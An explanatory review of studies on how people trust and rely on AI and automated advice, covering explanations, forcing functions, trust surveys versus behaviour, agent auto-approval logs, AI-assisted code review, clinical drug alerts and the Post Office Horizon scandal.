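Bansal and colleagues used AI systems that were about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer questions from a law school admission test. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. On the beer reviews, people who saw only the recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time, compared with 84% for the AI and 82% for people alone. People who also saw an explanation of the AI's answer were right 88% of the time.

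Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews and law questions, they tended to make people follow the AI more whether it was right or wrong, so people were more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could see the AI's mistakes for themselves. The trial can't show how much the confidence display helped, because nobody saw recommendations without it.

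Researchers have often judged explanations by whether they raise trust. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies, mostly of systems other than generative AI, and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. Sixty measured trust with surveys or questionnaires, and the rest used methods such as interviews and observation. This is good evidence that people tend to trust systems more when they find them explainable, but it doesn't show that the added trust is justified.

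Higher trust is an improvement only if people trusted the system too little before. A misleading explanation can raise trust, just as an honest one can. Atf and Lewis distinguish "trust enforcement", which presents selected information to make people trust a system, from "trust empowerment", which gives people all the relevant information and lets them decide whether to trust it. Their analysis covers both, so any correlation in it could come from either. To show that a remedy corrected trust, researchers would have to find that the remedy raised trust in reliable systems and lowered trust in unreliable ones.

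### When explanations make errors easier to find

Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people accept wrong advice when checking it isn't worth the effort. An explanation should then help if it makes checking much easier than solving the problem alone. Such an explanation lowers *c*, the effort of a check in the earlier rule for skipping checks.

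Vasconcelos et al. tested this with mazes that had four possible exits. An AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some of the 340 participants in the first study, it also highlighted its route through the maze, which passed through a wall when the AI was wrong. The highlighting made people less likely to accept wrong recommendations in the largest mazes, which measured 50 by 50 squares, but not in smaller ones, where finding the way out took less effort. It also made people more accurate overall in the largest mazes. Most of the AI's recommendations were right, so rejecting more of them at random would have lowered accuracy. The improvement therefore suggests that people got better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, although the accuracy comparison was not planned in advance.

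Another group read the same route as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right", and accepted wrong recommendations about as often as people given no explanation. In a small follow-up, the part of a wrong route beyond the wall appeared in blue, and none of the 15 participants who saw this accepted a wrong recommendation.

The mazes are a favourable case because every wrong answer came with a visible mistake. A chatbot can support a wrong answer with an explanation that has no obvious flaw. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, adds that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching how the model reached its answer. Even a careful reader may then learn little from it about whether the model made a mistake.

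### Showing the evidence

Sources give people something to check besides the AI's own account. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people used an AI that judged whether claims were true. Each participant saw eight claims with the AI's verdicts, half of them wrong verdicts, and decided whether to use each verdict or do more research. Everyone could open two documents the AI had based its verdict on. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and the AI's certainty as a percentage.

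| | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 73% | 36% | 37 points |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76% | 39% | 37 points |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 39 points |

People in all three groups could partly tell right verdicts from wrong ones, and neither kind of explanation significantly changed how often they used the right ones or the wrong ones. Without an explanation, 83% of participants opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those who had one. People therefore seem to have partly substituted explanations for the evidence, without making clearly better or worse decisions.

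Warren and colleagues conclude that access to the evidence helped people judge the AI. That is plausible, since participants said they used the evidence more than anything else, but the trial had no group without it and so could not show how much it contributed. How easily people can reach the evidence also matters. In this trial, 64% of participants opened both evidence documents for every claim, whereas people in Ding's experiment checked the citations for fewer than a tenth of the answers that had them. Warren's participants could read the documents next to the verdict, and their task was to evaluate it.

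The certainty percentages were less helpful. Warren and colleagues had balanced the claims so that the AI was right equally often at low and high certainty, but participants used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the low-certainty ones. They could not have known that the percentages were uninformative, and outside the experiment such percentages may well be informative. But the result shows that a confidence display can change how much people rely on an AI without improving their decisions.

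### Making people think before they accept

A **cognitive forcing function** interrupts people before they can accept an output automatically. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace so that the meal had fewer carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the suggestion.

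With the forcing functions, people followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient 48% of the time instead of 64%. When the AI was wrong, they found the right ingredient 27% of the time instead of 8%, though people with no AI found it 49% of the time. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 57% with the forcing functions and 56% without. These figures imply that when the AI was right, people followed it on about 67% of questions instead of 72%.

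By this estimate, the gap between following right and wrong advice grew from 8 to 19 points, so people did get better at telling right advice from wrong. Overall accuracy barely rose because the AI was usually right. People lost 5 points on the three-quarters of questions where it was right and gained 19 points on the quarter where it was wrong. If these rates stayed the same, the forcing functions would lower accuracy with any AI that was right more than about 79% of the time. That threshold is rough, because a small error in the overall figures would change it considerably.

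People in this trial who trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A designer who chose the interface with the highest trust ratings might therefore have picked one that led people to accept more errors.

Later trials have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing functions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The functions were particularly ineffective for people who don't enjoy demanding thought, and Buçinca and colleagues had also found signs that those who enjoy it benefited more.

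*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 214 participants reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for a writing task, some of which contained planted errors. To prompt participants to reconsider, the researchers asked some of them which assumptions lay behind the plan, some what would happen if a step changed, some both, and some neither. People asked about assumptions accepted fewer flawed drafts than those asked the what-if questions, but no group differed significantly from the one without prompts. When the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumption prompts were associated with less accurate reviews than no prompts. Participants rated the what-if questions as more helpful, but the trial is poor evidence that either kind of prompt helps.

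### Three remedies compared

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three ways to correct misplaced trust in advice from the language model GPT-4o. Each of 400 people answered two law school admission questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered alone, received advice and answered again. The researchers controlled the advice so that people saw good and bad advice about equally often.

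After every piece of advice, one group saw a disclaimer telling them to verify it. Another saw highlighting on words the model had given a low probability. A third saw the model's reasoning but not its answer, which they had to work out. The table shows how often people in each group switched to the model's answer on the law questions when it differed from their own.

| | Followed helpful advice | Followed unhelpful advice | Gap |
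|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Unstated answer | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

Highlighting words and leaving the answer unstated each mostly lowered reliance on both good and bad advice, although the decreases for good advice were not statistically significant. Highlighting may have been hard to use because a model can give a word a low probability just because it could have phrased the same point differently. Only the disclaimer seemed to raise reliance on good advice and lower reliance on bad advice. This is surprising because the same disclaimer followed right and wrong advice, so it couldn't show people which advice to doubt. If the effect is real, the disclaimer probably worked by making people read more carefully.

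The disclaimer's apparent benefit may not be real. Bo and colleagues measured success by dividing the rate of following helpful advice by the rate of following unhelpful advice. The disclaimer raised this ratio from 1.17 to 1.62 on one task, a barely significant change (*p* = 0.04), but did not significantly improve it on the jar task. With three remedies and two tasks, there were at least six chances to get such a result by luck. None of the remedies significantly changed the accuracy of people's final answers on either task.

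The ratio can also rise without any improvement in discrimination. For the jars, Bo and colleagues had to decide how far towards the advice people must move to count as relying on it. In the group with no remedy, the ratio was 1.07 if any movement counted, 1.32 if people had to move more than halfway and 1.45 if they had to adopt the advice almost completely. The answers were the same in all three cases, so a higher ratio may show only that less reliance was counted.

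Everyone in this trial also answered before seeing the advice, which is itself a forcing function. The remedies might have had larger effects on people who would otherwise have consulted the chatbot first.

### When a remedy costs more than it saves

These remedies are easiest to justify when the system is often wrong or its errors do serious harm. But people lose time and good advice whenever the remedies are used, including the many times the system is right.

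Bo's figures show that whether these remedies help depends on how reliable the system is. Suppose that in every disagreement either the person or the AI is right, and that people follow good and bad advice at the rates in the table. Highlighting would then increase the number of right answers only if the AI were right in fewer than 56% of disagreements, and unstated answers only if it were right in fewer than 70%. If the AI were right in 90 out of 100 disagreements, unstated answers would make people reject about 7 more right answers and only 2 more wrong ones. That could still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer did at least four times as much harm as rejecting a right one. A fact-checker who doubts a correct verdict may lose only an hour of research, while one who publishes a wrong verdict may mislead thousands of readers. But on a test, where both mistakes count the same, unstated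 answers would lower the score.

The remedies also take time. Leaving answers unstated nearly doubled the time people spent on advice about the jars, relative to the time they had spent on their own estimates. Disclaimers took little extra time, but Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a message that never changes. Their trial couldn't test this because it asked each person only four questions.

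People may become less willing to make the effort to consider advice, even when it is good. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had people make personal finance decisions with an AI that advised them on either every decision or only some. The advice was always sound, but participants never learned whether it was right. When the AI advised on every decision, people who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted less of its advice over time. Withholding advice on some decisions reduced this decline and made them more likely to accept the advice they did get. It tended to have the opposite effect on people who thought they knew little about finance.

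Wolczynski and colleagues chose at random when the AI would withhold its advice, and none of the advice it gave was bad, so the experiment can't show whether doing so helps people tell good advice from bad. A real system could withhold the answers most likely to be wrong. This would improve the remaining advice, but it would leave less knowledgeable people without help on what may be the hardest questions.

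Designers could reduce these drawbacks by using a remedy only when an output is doubtful. Bansal and colleagues tried this, presenting arguments for both possible answers when the AI's confidence was below its median and only for the AI's answer when confidence was higher. The approach looked promising for the reviews because 7 of the AI's 8 errors in each set of 50 were in the less confident half. People agreed with the AI less often when its confidence was low, but their final accuracy was not significantly better than with the confidence display alone. Bansal and colleagues point out that people who doubted the AI's answer still had to find the right one themselves.

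## Surveys and ratings compared with behaviour

Most of the evidence suggests that how much people say they trust a system is a poor guide to how much they rely on it. Even a rough guide would be useful, because surveying people is much cheaper than watching them use the system.

### Do people who trust a system more rely on it more?

*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both. "Dependence" here means reliance, including switching a machine on and agreeing with its recommendations. The average correlation across people was low, so people who trust automation more don't necessarily use it more.

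An earlier version of the review appears in Patton's dissertation. There Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, lists 25 correlations from experiments and gives their average as 0.15, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They range from −0.23 to 0.71. If trust and reliance both follow bell curves and have a correlation of $r$, the chance that the more trusting of two people also relies on the machine more is

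$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

For a correlation of 0.15 this is 55%, which is little better than tossing a coin.

The average is uncertain, partly because 11 of the 25 correlations come from two articles. Weighting each correlation by its number of participants gives an average of about 0.16, but this falls to 0.10 without the largest article. Another article reported a significant correlation for one kind of reliance but gave no figure for a non-significant one, and this omission probably raised the average.

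Trust may still have a large effect on what each person does. In Lee and Moray's simulated plant, a model based on trust and self-confidence explained most of the changes in operators' reliance over time. Yet the three correlations Patton lists across the 18 participants in their 1992 experiment are all slightly negative. Both results are possible because the model includes each operator's personal bias towards automatic or manual control. For example, one operator may leave a pump on automatic 80% of the time and another 20%, and both may use automatic control less after a fault.

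Self-confidence also weakens the correlation. Suppose that people's use of a machine depends only on their trust minus their self-confidence, and that both vary equally from person to person. If trust and self-confidence have a correlation of $\rho$, the correlation between trust and use is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

This is 0.71 if trust and self-confidence are unrelated, and 0.50 if their correlation is 0.5. It would fall to 0.15 only if their correlation were about 0.96, which is implausible. So self-confidence alone can't explain the weak result, although it does seem to matter. In Patton's own experiments, people managed a warehouse or looked for hostile ships, and those with higher trust and lower self-confidence used the automation more.

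Imprecise measurement is another possible cause of the weak correlation between trust ratings and use. If random error makes up 20% of the variation in trust ratings and 50% of the variation in measured use, a true correlation of 0.24, which is still weak, will appear as 0.15.

Even a strong correlation between trust and use wouldn't show that trust leads to use. Patton cites a 1989 suggestion by Thomas Sheridan that use leads to trust, because we want to trust the things we depend on.

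### What happens when reliability changes

Experiments that vary a machine's reliability give more consistent results. In the six such articles that Patton reviewed, trust and reliance both tended to rise with reliability. Several studies also found that trust statistically explained part of the link between reliability and reliance. Patton and Wickens later estimated that reliability had twice as large an effect on trust ratings as on reliance, the figure that Short cites.

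That figure depends on treating a point on a rating scale as comparable to a percentage point of use. It also doesn't prove that people responded too little. Suppose the shopkeeper, who is right 60% of the time alone, must either follow an assistant on every question or ignore it. She should follow it whether it is right 70% or 90% of the time. If it improves from the lower figure to the higher, her trust should rise, but her reliance should stay at 100%. In practice, people seldom rely on good aids that much, so their reliance can usually still rise.

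A company that improves its system and sees trust ratings rise should therefore expect use to change less than the ratings did. If a survey finds that Ana trusts the system more than Ben does, that is even weaker evidence that she will use it more.

### Trust and how often people look

People who trust a machine may use it no more than others but watch it less closely. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023), a NASA conference paper, combined three experiments that tracked where people looked. People who trusted the automation's performance more looked less often at the task it was handling. Trust based on how the automation worked, or on what its designers built it for, had no such relationship with how often people looked.

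This fits Lee and See's distinction between three bases of trust. Believing that a machine performs well is a direct reason to watch it less, and a stronger one than believing that its makers meant well. A survey that measures only general trust would mix these beliefs together. Causation could also run both ways, since people who watch a machine less see fewer of its failures.

Patton gives an average correlation of −0.31 between trust and visual monitoring, which is stronger than the one between trust and use. That average comes from three correlations in only two studies, with 35 and 6 participants. Patton left out a third study, in which 45 people could open extra information before they accepted or rejected a machine's suggestion. People with more trust opened the information more often, with a correlation of 0.35.

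Checking a chatbot's source is more like opening extra information than glancing at a dial. The evidence on this kind of checking conflicts, because the more trusting participants in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues visited fewer websites.

People also look at automated tasks less when they are busy, so a drop in monitoring doesn't always mean that trust has grown. Patton describes one study in which a heavier workload made people look at an automated task less while their trust stayed the same, and another in which they looked less even though their trust fell.

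### Preferring a human but following the AI

In 2026 the psychologists Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes published three experiments on investment advice, with more than 1,250 participants in total. *Ненавидите нейросети?* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes the method. Participants said whether they would rather have advice from a person or an AI, and most chose a person. They then made a provisional investment with real money at stake, received advice from a randomly assigned human or AI adviser, and could change the amount.

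The AI's advice changed participants' decisions about as much as a human adviser's did. One of the experiments also measured trust, and in it participants who trusted AI less were more likely to prefer a human adviser but were no less responsive to the AI's advice.

An earlier poster by Musso and Kappes, *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (2023), reports two experiments of this type, with 138 and 578 participants. The average preference in the first was about 57 on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer an AI) to 100 (strongly prefer a human). In each round, people moved an average of 43% of the way from their first decision towards the advice. Their stated intention to take an adviser's advice predicted what they did better than their stated preference between advisers.

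So a majority can prefer human advisers without preferring them by much. A question about preference also asks people to compare two advisers, whereas a decision about how far to follow one of them depends on how good that adviser is compared with oneself. Suppose that a person's own estimates are typically off by $s$ and an adviser's by $a$, and that their errors are independent and don't lean in either direction. The person should then move towards the advice by a share of

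$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+a^2}$$

If someone expects their own estimate to be off by 10, a human adviser's by 9 and an AI's by 10, they should move their estimate 55% of the way towards the human's advice and 50% of the way towards the AI's. If asked to choose between the two advisers, the same person should pick the human every time.

Another, simpler explanation may be that people can dislike AI for reasons that have little bearing on how they judge a particular piece of advice, as Musso and Kappes suggest. Someone who objects to AI because of its effect on jobs may still think its investment advice makes sense.

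Musso and Kappes report that participants who strongly preferred one kind of adviser followed that kind more. They did not test whether the AI's advice was profitable or accurate, so their results can't show whether the people who distrusted AI were following it too much.

*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) found a larger contrast between preference and behaviour. In three experiments with 1,176 participants, people followed ChatGPT's investment recommendations more often than a financial professional's, and were more satisfied with them. Yet when participants could choose their adviser, most picked the professional. The paper attributes this to uncertainty about what AI can do, which people resolve only when they see its recommendations.

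Other evidence suggests that attitudes do matter. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis which found that people strongly preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it. This seems to conflict with the investment experiments, but the findings could be compatible if many of the studies in the meta-analysis recorded what people said they would do rather than how much they changed a decision.

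Attitudes may also affect how well people use advice. Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* describes an experiment in which people tried to tell real faces from synthetic ones. Participants with more positive attitudes to AI did worse, but only when their guidance came from an AI rather than a person. Measuring how often participants followed the AI could miss this link between attitude and discrimination, in the sense used earlier.

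### What large surveys report

The University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. According to *Invisible AI*, a compilation of survey results by the company DEJAN, 46% were willing to trust AI systems. That figure is now almost two years old, so most respondents had in mind much weaker systems than today's.

Surveys about particular uses produce very different figures. DEJAN also lists a 2026 survey of about 100,000 people in 48 markets by the Reuters Institute, which studies journalism. In that survey, 20% trusted news from AI chatbots and 37% trusted news overall, so part of the distrust of chatbot news may be distrust of news in general. In a survey by Bentley University and the polling company Gallup, 69% thought AI would do worse than a person at screening job candidates. This question is about performance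 on a stated task, so it is closer to measuring perceived reliability than a question about trust in AI is.

Comparisons can also make the same level of trust sound high or low, since people can trust AI more than celebrities and still not trust it much. *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports a July 2026 survey by the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, on the use of AI for investment research. City AM's *Brits increasingly turning to ChatGPT for investment advice* reports a survey of 1,000 British adults, which found that 55% had used AI platforms for financial guidance in the past year, although trust in AI remained limited.

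People also limit their use of AI for reasons unrelated to wrong answers. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that 42% of respondents deliberately limited their use of AI, largely because of concerns such as privacy. But some people use AI without wanting to. Roar News reports that 70% of people in the survey thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid exposure to AI, and quotes a respondent who used AI every day but wished it didn't exist.

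These totals are easy to misread. If 60% of people use a system and only 46% trust it, a headline might announce that people rely on AI they don't trust. The two totals alone allow anything between these extremes:

| | Everyone who trusts it uses it | Everyone who distrusts it uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Use it and trust it | 46% | 6% |
| Use it without trusting it | 14% | 54% |
| Trust it without using it | 0% | 40% |
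| Neither | 40% | 0% |

In the Reuters Institute's figures, 10% of respondents got news from a chatbot every week and 20% trusted such news. These totals don't show whether all of the weekly users trusted it or none did. Trust and use would go closely together in the first case and be nearly opposites in the second. To tell the cases apart, researchers have to report the same people's answers to both questions.

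### When low trust and high use are both reasonable

Someone who doubts an AI system can still gain from using it if its outputs are quick to check. Suppose that doing a task alone takes $d$ minutes and checking the AI's version takes $c$ minutes. Assume that asking the AI takes no time, a check catches every error, and a wrong output is useless, so that the user must then do the task alone. Using the AI and checking its work takes an average of $c+(1-p)d$ minutes, where $p$ is the chance that it is right. This is less than $d$ when

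$$p>\frac{c}{d}$$

If the shopkeeper needs 20 minutes to write a routine letter and 2 minutes to read a draft, the AI is worth using as long as more than 10% of its drafts are good. Whether she should also skip the check depends on how much extra harm an error would do if it got through. The table gives both thresholds for three of her tasks, with time and harm measured in minutes.

| Task | Doing it alone | Checking | Extra cost of a missed error | Worth using if right more than | Worth skipping the check if right more than |
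|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine letter | 20 | 2 | 40 | 10% | 95% |
| Ideas for a window display | 20 | 2 | 3 | 10% | 33% |
| Export rule | 20 | 18 | 600 | 90% | 97% |

If a business owner thinks an AI is right half the time on every task, she should use it for letters and check each one, use its display ideas without checking, and look up export rules herself. In a survey, she might sensibly report both that she uses AI every day and that she doesn't trust it.

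Her answers would be more worrying if she mostly asked about export rules. Checking what the AI says about a rule takes her almost as long as looking it up herself, so the AI saves her little time unless she skips the check, which she shouldn't do when it is right only 50% of the time. Low trust and high use are therefore reassuring only if people check, or if errors do little harm.

People's reports that they check answers are weak evidence that they do. Ding's participants seldom opened the citations they were shown. A respondent who says "I always check important answers" may be sincere but be thinking of the few answers that looked wrong.

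### Different measurements under one name

Studies disagree partly because researchers use "trust" to mean different things. Patton cites a 2021 review that found more than 30 ways of measuring trust in automation, including questionnaires, heart rate, eye movements and how often people follow a machine's advice. The most widely cited measure is a questionnaire that Jian and colleagues published in 2000. In *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) compared established trust questionnaires and concluded that they measured two different things.

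Raees and Papangelis distinguish **perceived trust**, which people report, from **demonstrated trust**, which researchers infer from behaviour such as accepting advice. In the definitions used here, demonstrated trust is reliance, so a study that measures only demonstrated trust can't test whether trust leads to reliance.

Agreement with an AI can be a misleading measure even of reliance. Suppose two people answer yes-or-no questions without seeing the AI's answers. The AI is right 80% of the time, the first person 60% and the second 90%. If each person's errors are independent of the AI's, the first will agree with the AI 56% of the time and the second 74%. A researcher who took agreement for trust would conclude that both people trusted the AI and that the more accurate one trusted it more, although neither had seen its answers.

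To avoid this problem, researchers can have people answer before they see the advice and then let them revise. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this design, 4 showed the advice at the outset, and some used both. Having people answer first measures the advice's influence better, but it also pushes them to think the question through themselves, and most chatbot users don't answer first.

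All 22 studies objectively measured whether people relied on AI when they should have, and 20 also used subjective measures. But the studies defined appropriate reliance differently. Raees and Papangelis sort them into three views of it, two of which account for ten studies each. The remedies tested improved appropriate reliance in seven studies, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six. Some of these differences may be real, but others could come from the measures. Twenty of the studies recruited novices, so they offer little guidance about professionals who use AI in their own field.

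### What a survey cannot establish about over-reliance

Suppose two people both tell a pollster that they trust AI "a lot" and rarely check its answers. One asks it for window display ideas, and the other asks how much export duty to pay. The first is probably relying on AI sensibly, while the second may face a large bill. The survey doesn't distinguish between them because it doesn't record how accurate the AI is on each person's questions, what alternatives they have, or the consequences of a mistake.

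Surveys of users can't measure an AI's accuracy, because respondents can report only the errors they noticed, and those who check least will notice fewest. If an assistant makes 20 errors in 100 tasks, a user who checks every answer can report all 20, while a user who checks one in ten can expect to find 2. The assistant would appear more accurate from the second user's report, even though that user is at greater risk from its errors.

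Researchers could learn more by asking respondents to estimate an AI's accuracy on a stated set of questions and then testing it on those questions. This would show whether respondents overestimated its accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues made this comparison for chatbot answers in an experiment. It wouldn't show what people do when they are in a hurry or when the consequences of a mistake will fall on their employer. For that, researchers need records of actual use, preferably from the same people who answered the survey.

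## Usage records and failures of deployed systems

Companies that run AI systems keep logs of how people use them at work, where mistakes have real consequences. These logs can show that people check the output less than they used to, but are less useful for finding out why. People may check less because the system has earned their trust, out of habit, or because they are short of time.

### Approving and interrupting a coding agent

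Claude Code is an AI agent that writes and runs software. By default it asks for approval before each action, but users can turn on full auto-approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people who had used the agent for fewer than 50 sessions chose full auto-approval about 20% of the time, while people who had reached 750 sessions chose it more than 40% of the time. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

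Anthropic believes that users change strategy as they gain experience, from approving each of an agent's steps to letting it work and intervening when something goes wrong.

Some of the rise in interruptions would happen even if nobody watched more closely, because users who approve every action can stop a mistake by refusing permission and so have less need to interrupt. Suppose people interrupt 1% of turns when they approve actions by hand and 21% when they don't, and all sessions are equally long. Moving from 20% to 40% auto-approval would then raise the average from 5% to 9% by itself. A difference that large between the two modes seems unlikely, which suggests that closer attention explains part of the rise. But not every interruption responds to an error. In about a third of them, users supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing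 too much.

The best evidence that users' trust in the agent was justified comes from its use by Anthropic's staff. Between August and December, its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, and the average number of times they intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The staff may also have learned to give it better instructions, and they are not typical users because they work for the company that makes it.

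Habit could produce the same trend. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison writes that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them behave safely. If so, many new users who approve actions by hand aren't really checking them, and switching to auto-approval changes the log more than it changes how much they check. The trend could also appear without any user changing their behavior. If people who dislike giving an agent freedom tend to stop using it early, those who reach 750 sessions will mostly be people who liked auto-approval from the start.

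Letting an agent act without approval can be sensible when its mistakes are easy to undo. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public programming interface were irreversible. Its logs don't show how often the actions users let through were wrong, so we can't use them to judge whether experienced users rely on the agent too much.

### Reviewing code that AI wrote

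Programmers usually submit a change to shared code as a "pull request", which a colleague reviews before it takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose management had set a goal of using AI to double pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the company was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written. The share reviewed by at least one person had fallen from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by an AI tool had risen from about 19% to 84%.

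The company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so these percentages don't necessarily mean that reviewers had stopped making an effort. The table shows roughly what happened for every 100 pull requests at the start.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Commented on by a human reviewer | 39 | 65 |
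| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

Human reviewers were commenting on two-thirds more pull requests than before, but about the same number per reviewer. This fits He and colleagues' finding that the typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month. Approvals without comments roughly doubled. So the company had about nine times as many pull requests that no person had looked at, even though its reviewers were doing more work.

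Lack of time explains the skipped reviews better than trust in AI does. If reviewers were skipping pull requests because they trusted AI, they should have skipped the AI-written ones more often. But when He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, human reviewers were about as likely to look at the AI-written ones as the others. They also wrote about 9% more comments on the AI-written ones and took about 20% longer to get from the first review to the final decision. Towards the end of the period, the company began sending some pull requests through automatic review and approval, and engineers who distrusted the automatic reviewer may have had no say in that.

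Studies of other projects also suggest something more complicated than a general loss of vigilance. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects, where people reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 points lower, but weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap, so a few very prolific contributors seem to account for it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites one study in which many AI-written pull requests received no review, and another in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-written code than on human-written code.

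Using AI to review code may not relieve the pressure on reviewers either. Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that people adopt AI review because they have too much to review, and the accompanying survey gives no sign that AI review solves that problem.

Whether the company was relying on AI too much depends on how many faults got through. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes after they adopted AI, which is some evidence against a sudden fall in quality. But a team can reverse a faulty change only after somebody notices the fault, and fewer people were checking changes. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain. The company could learn more by having engineers carefully review a random sample of the pull requests that no person had checked.

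### When clinicians override alerts

Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, dangerous drug combinations and unsuitable doses, and records whether they follow the warnings. In 2006 Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of these drug safety alerts and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of them. An override may be the right decision, so even a high override rate is not necessarily evidence of disuse.

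In 2014 Karen Nanji and colleagues published a study of 157,483 alerts in outpatient care. Clinicians had overridden about 53% of them. The researchers checked a sample of the overrides against patients' records and judged 53% appropriate. Clinicians overrode alerts about kidney function and allergies at similar rates, 78% and 77%, but the researchers judged only 12% of the kidney overrides appropriate, compared with 92% of the allergy overrides. That is about 69 inappropriate overrides per 100 kidney alerts and 6 per 100 allergy alerts.

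Clinicians were therefore under-relying on the kidney alerts but probably not on the allergy alerts, although they overrode both equally often. A doctor may have good reason to override an allergy alert, such as knowing that the patient has since taken the same drug safely when the software has only an old note of a reaction. Doctors may override kidney alerts because both kinds of warning interrupt them in much the same way, and someone who has learned to dismiss allergy alerts may dismiss a kidney alert without reading it.

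The record doesn't show whether a doctor read the alert and disagreed or dismissed it unread, and the two need different justifications. Suppose that reading an alert properly takes half a minute, and that an injury to the patient is as bad as losing 1,000 minutes. Reading is then worthwhile if it prevents an injury more than once in 2,000 alerts. Changing the prescription has drawbacks of its own, so an alert must be right more often than that to justify following it without further thought.

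### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Between 1999 and 2015, more than 900 people who ran local post offices in the UK were wrongfully prosecuted, according to BCS (2025), the British professional body for computing. Faults in Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office, had made money appear to be missing from their branches.

The Post Office maintained that Horizon was robust, so it treated shortfalls as signs of theft, false accounting or carelessness. Its contracts also allowed it to demand the missing money from subpostmasters, which gave it little reason to look for another explanation.

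There was plenty of evidence that Horizon, the Post Office's branch accounting system, was unreliable, but the people who needed that evidence didn't have it. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors, and its staff could change branch accounts remotely. Each subpostmaster saw only the unexplained shortfalls in their own branch, and many later said that the Post Office's helpline had told them nobody else was having the problem. Hundreds of similar complaints from people who don't know each other are much stronger evidence of a software fault than a single complaint. In 2013 a barrister, Simon Clarke, warned the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who had given expert evidence for it had failed to disclose bugs he knew about. The High Court ruled in 2019 that the early version of Horizon was not remotely robust, but the Post Office didn't give Clarke's advice to the people convicted in its prosecutions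 until 2020.

Horizon was probably right most of the time, but many of the shortfalls it reported could still have been false. For example, if 10,000 branches each produced one set of accounts a month, there would be 120,000 sets a year. If software errors created a false serious shortfall in one set out of 2,000, and theft caused a real one in another one out of 2,000, Horizon would be right 99.95% of the time, yet 60 of the 120 shortfalls it reported each year would be false. Courts mainly saw cases with shortfalls, so a good overall record would have been little help in judging whether a shortfall was real.

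English courts nevertheless presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. Until 2000, a party that relied on a computer's records had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected them. The Law Commission, which advises the government on reforming the law, had recommended in 1997 that this requirement be dropped. Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, argues that the Commission based its recommendation on simple devices for testing drivers' breath.

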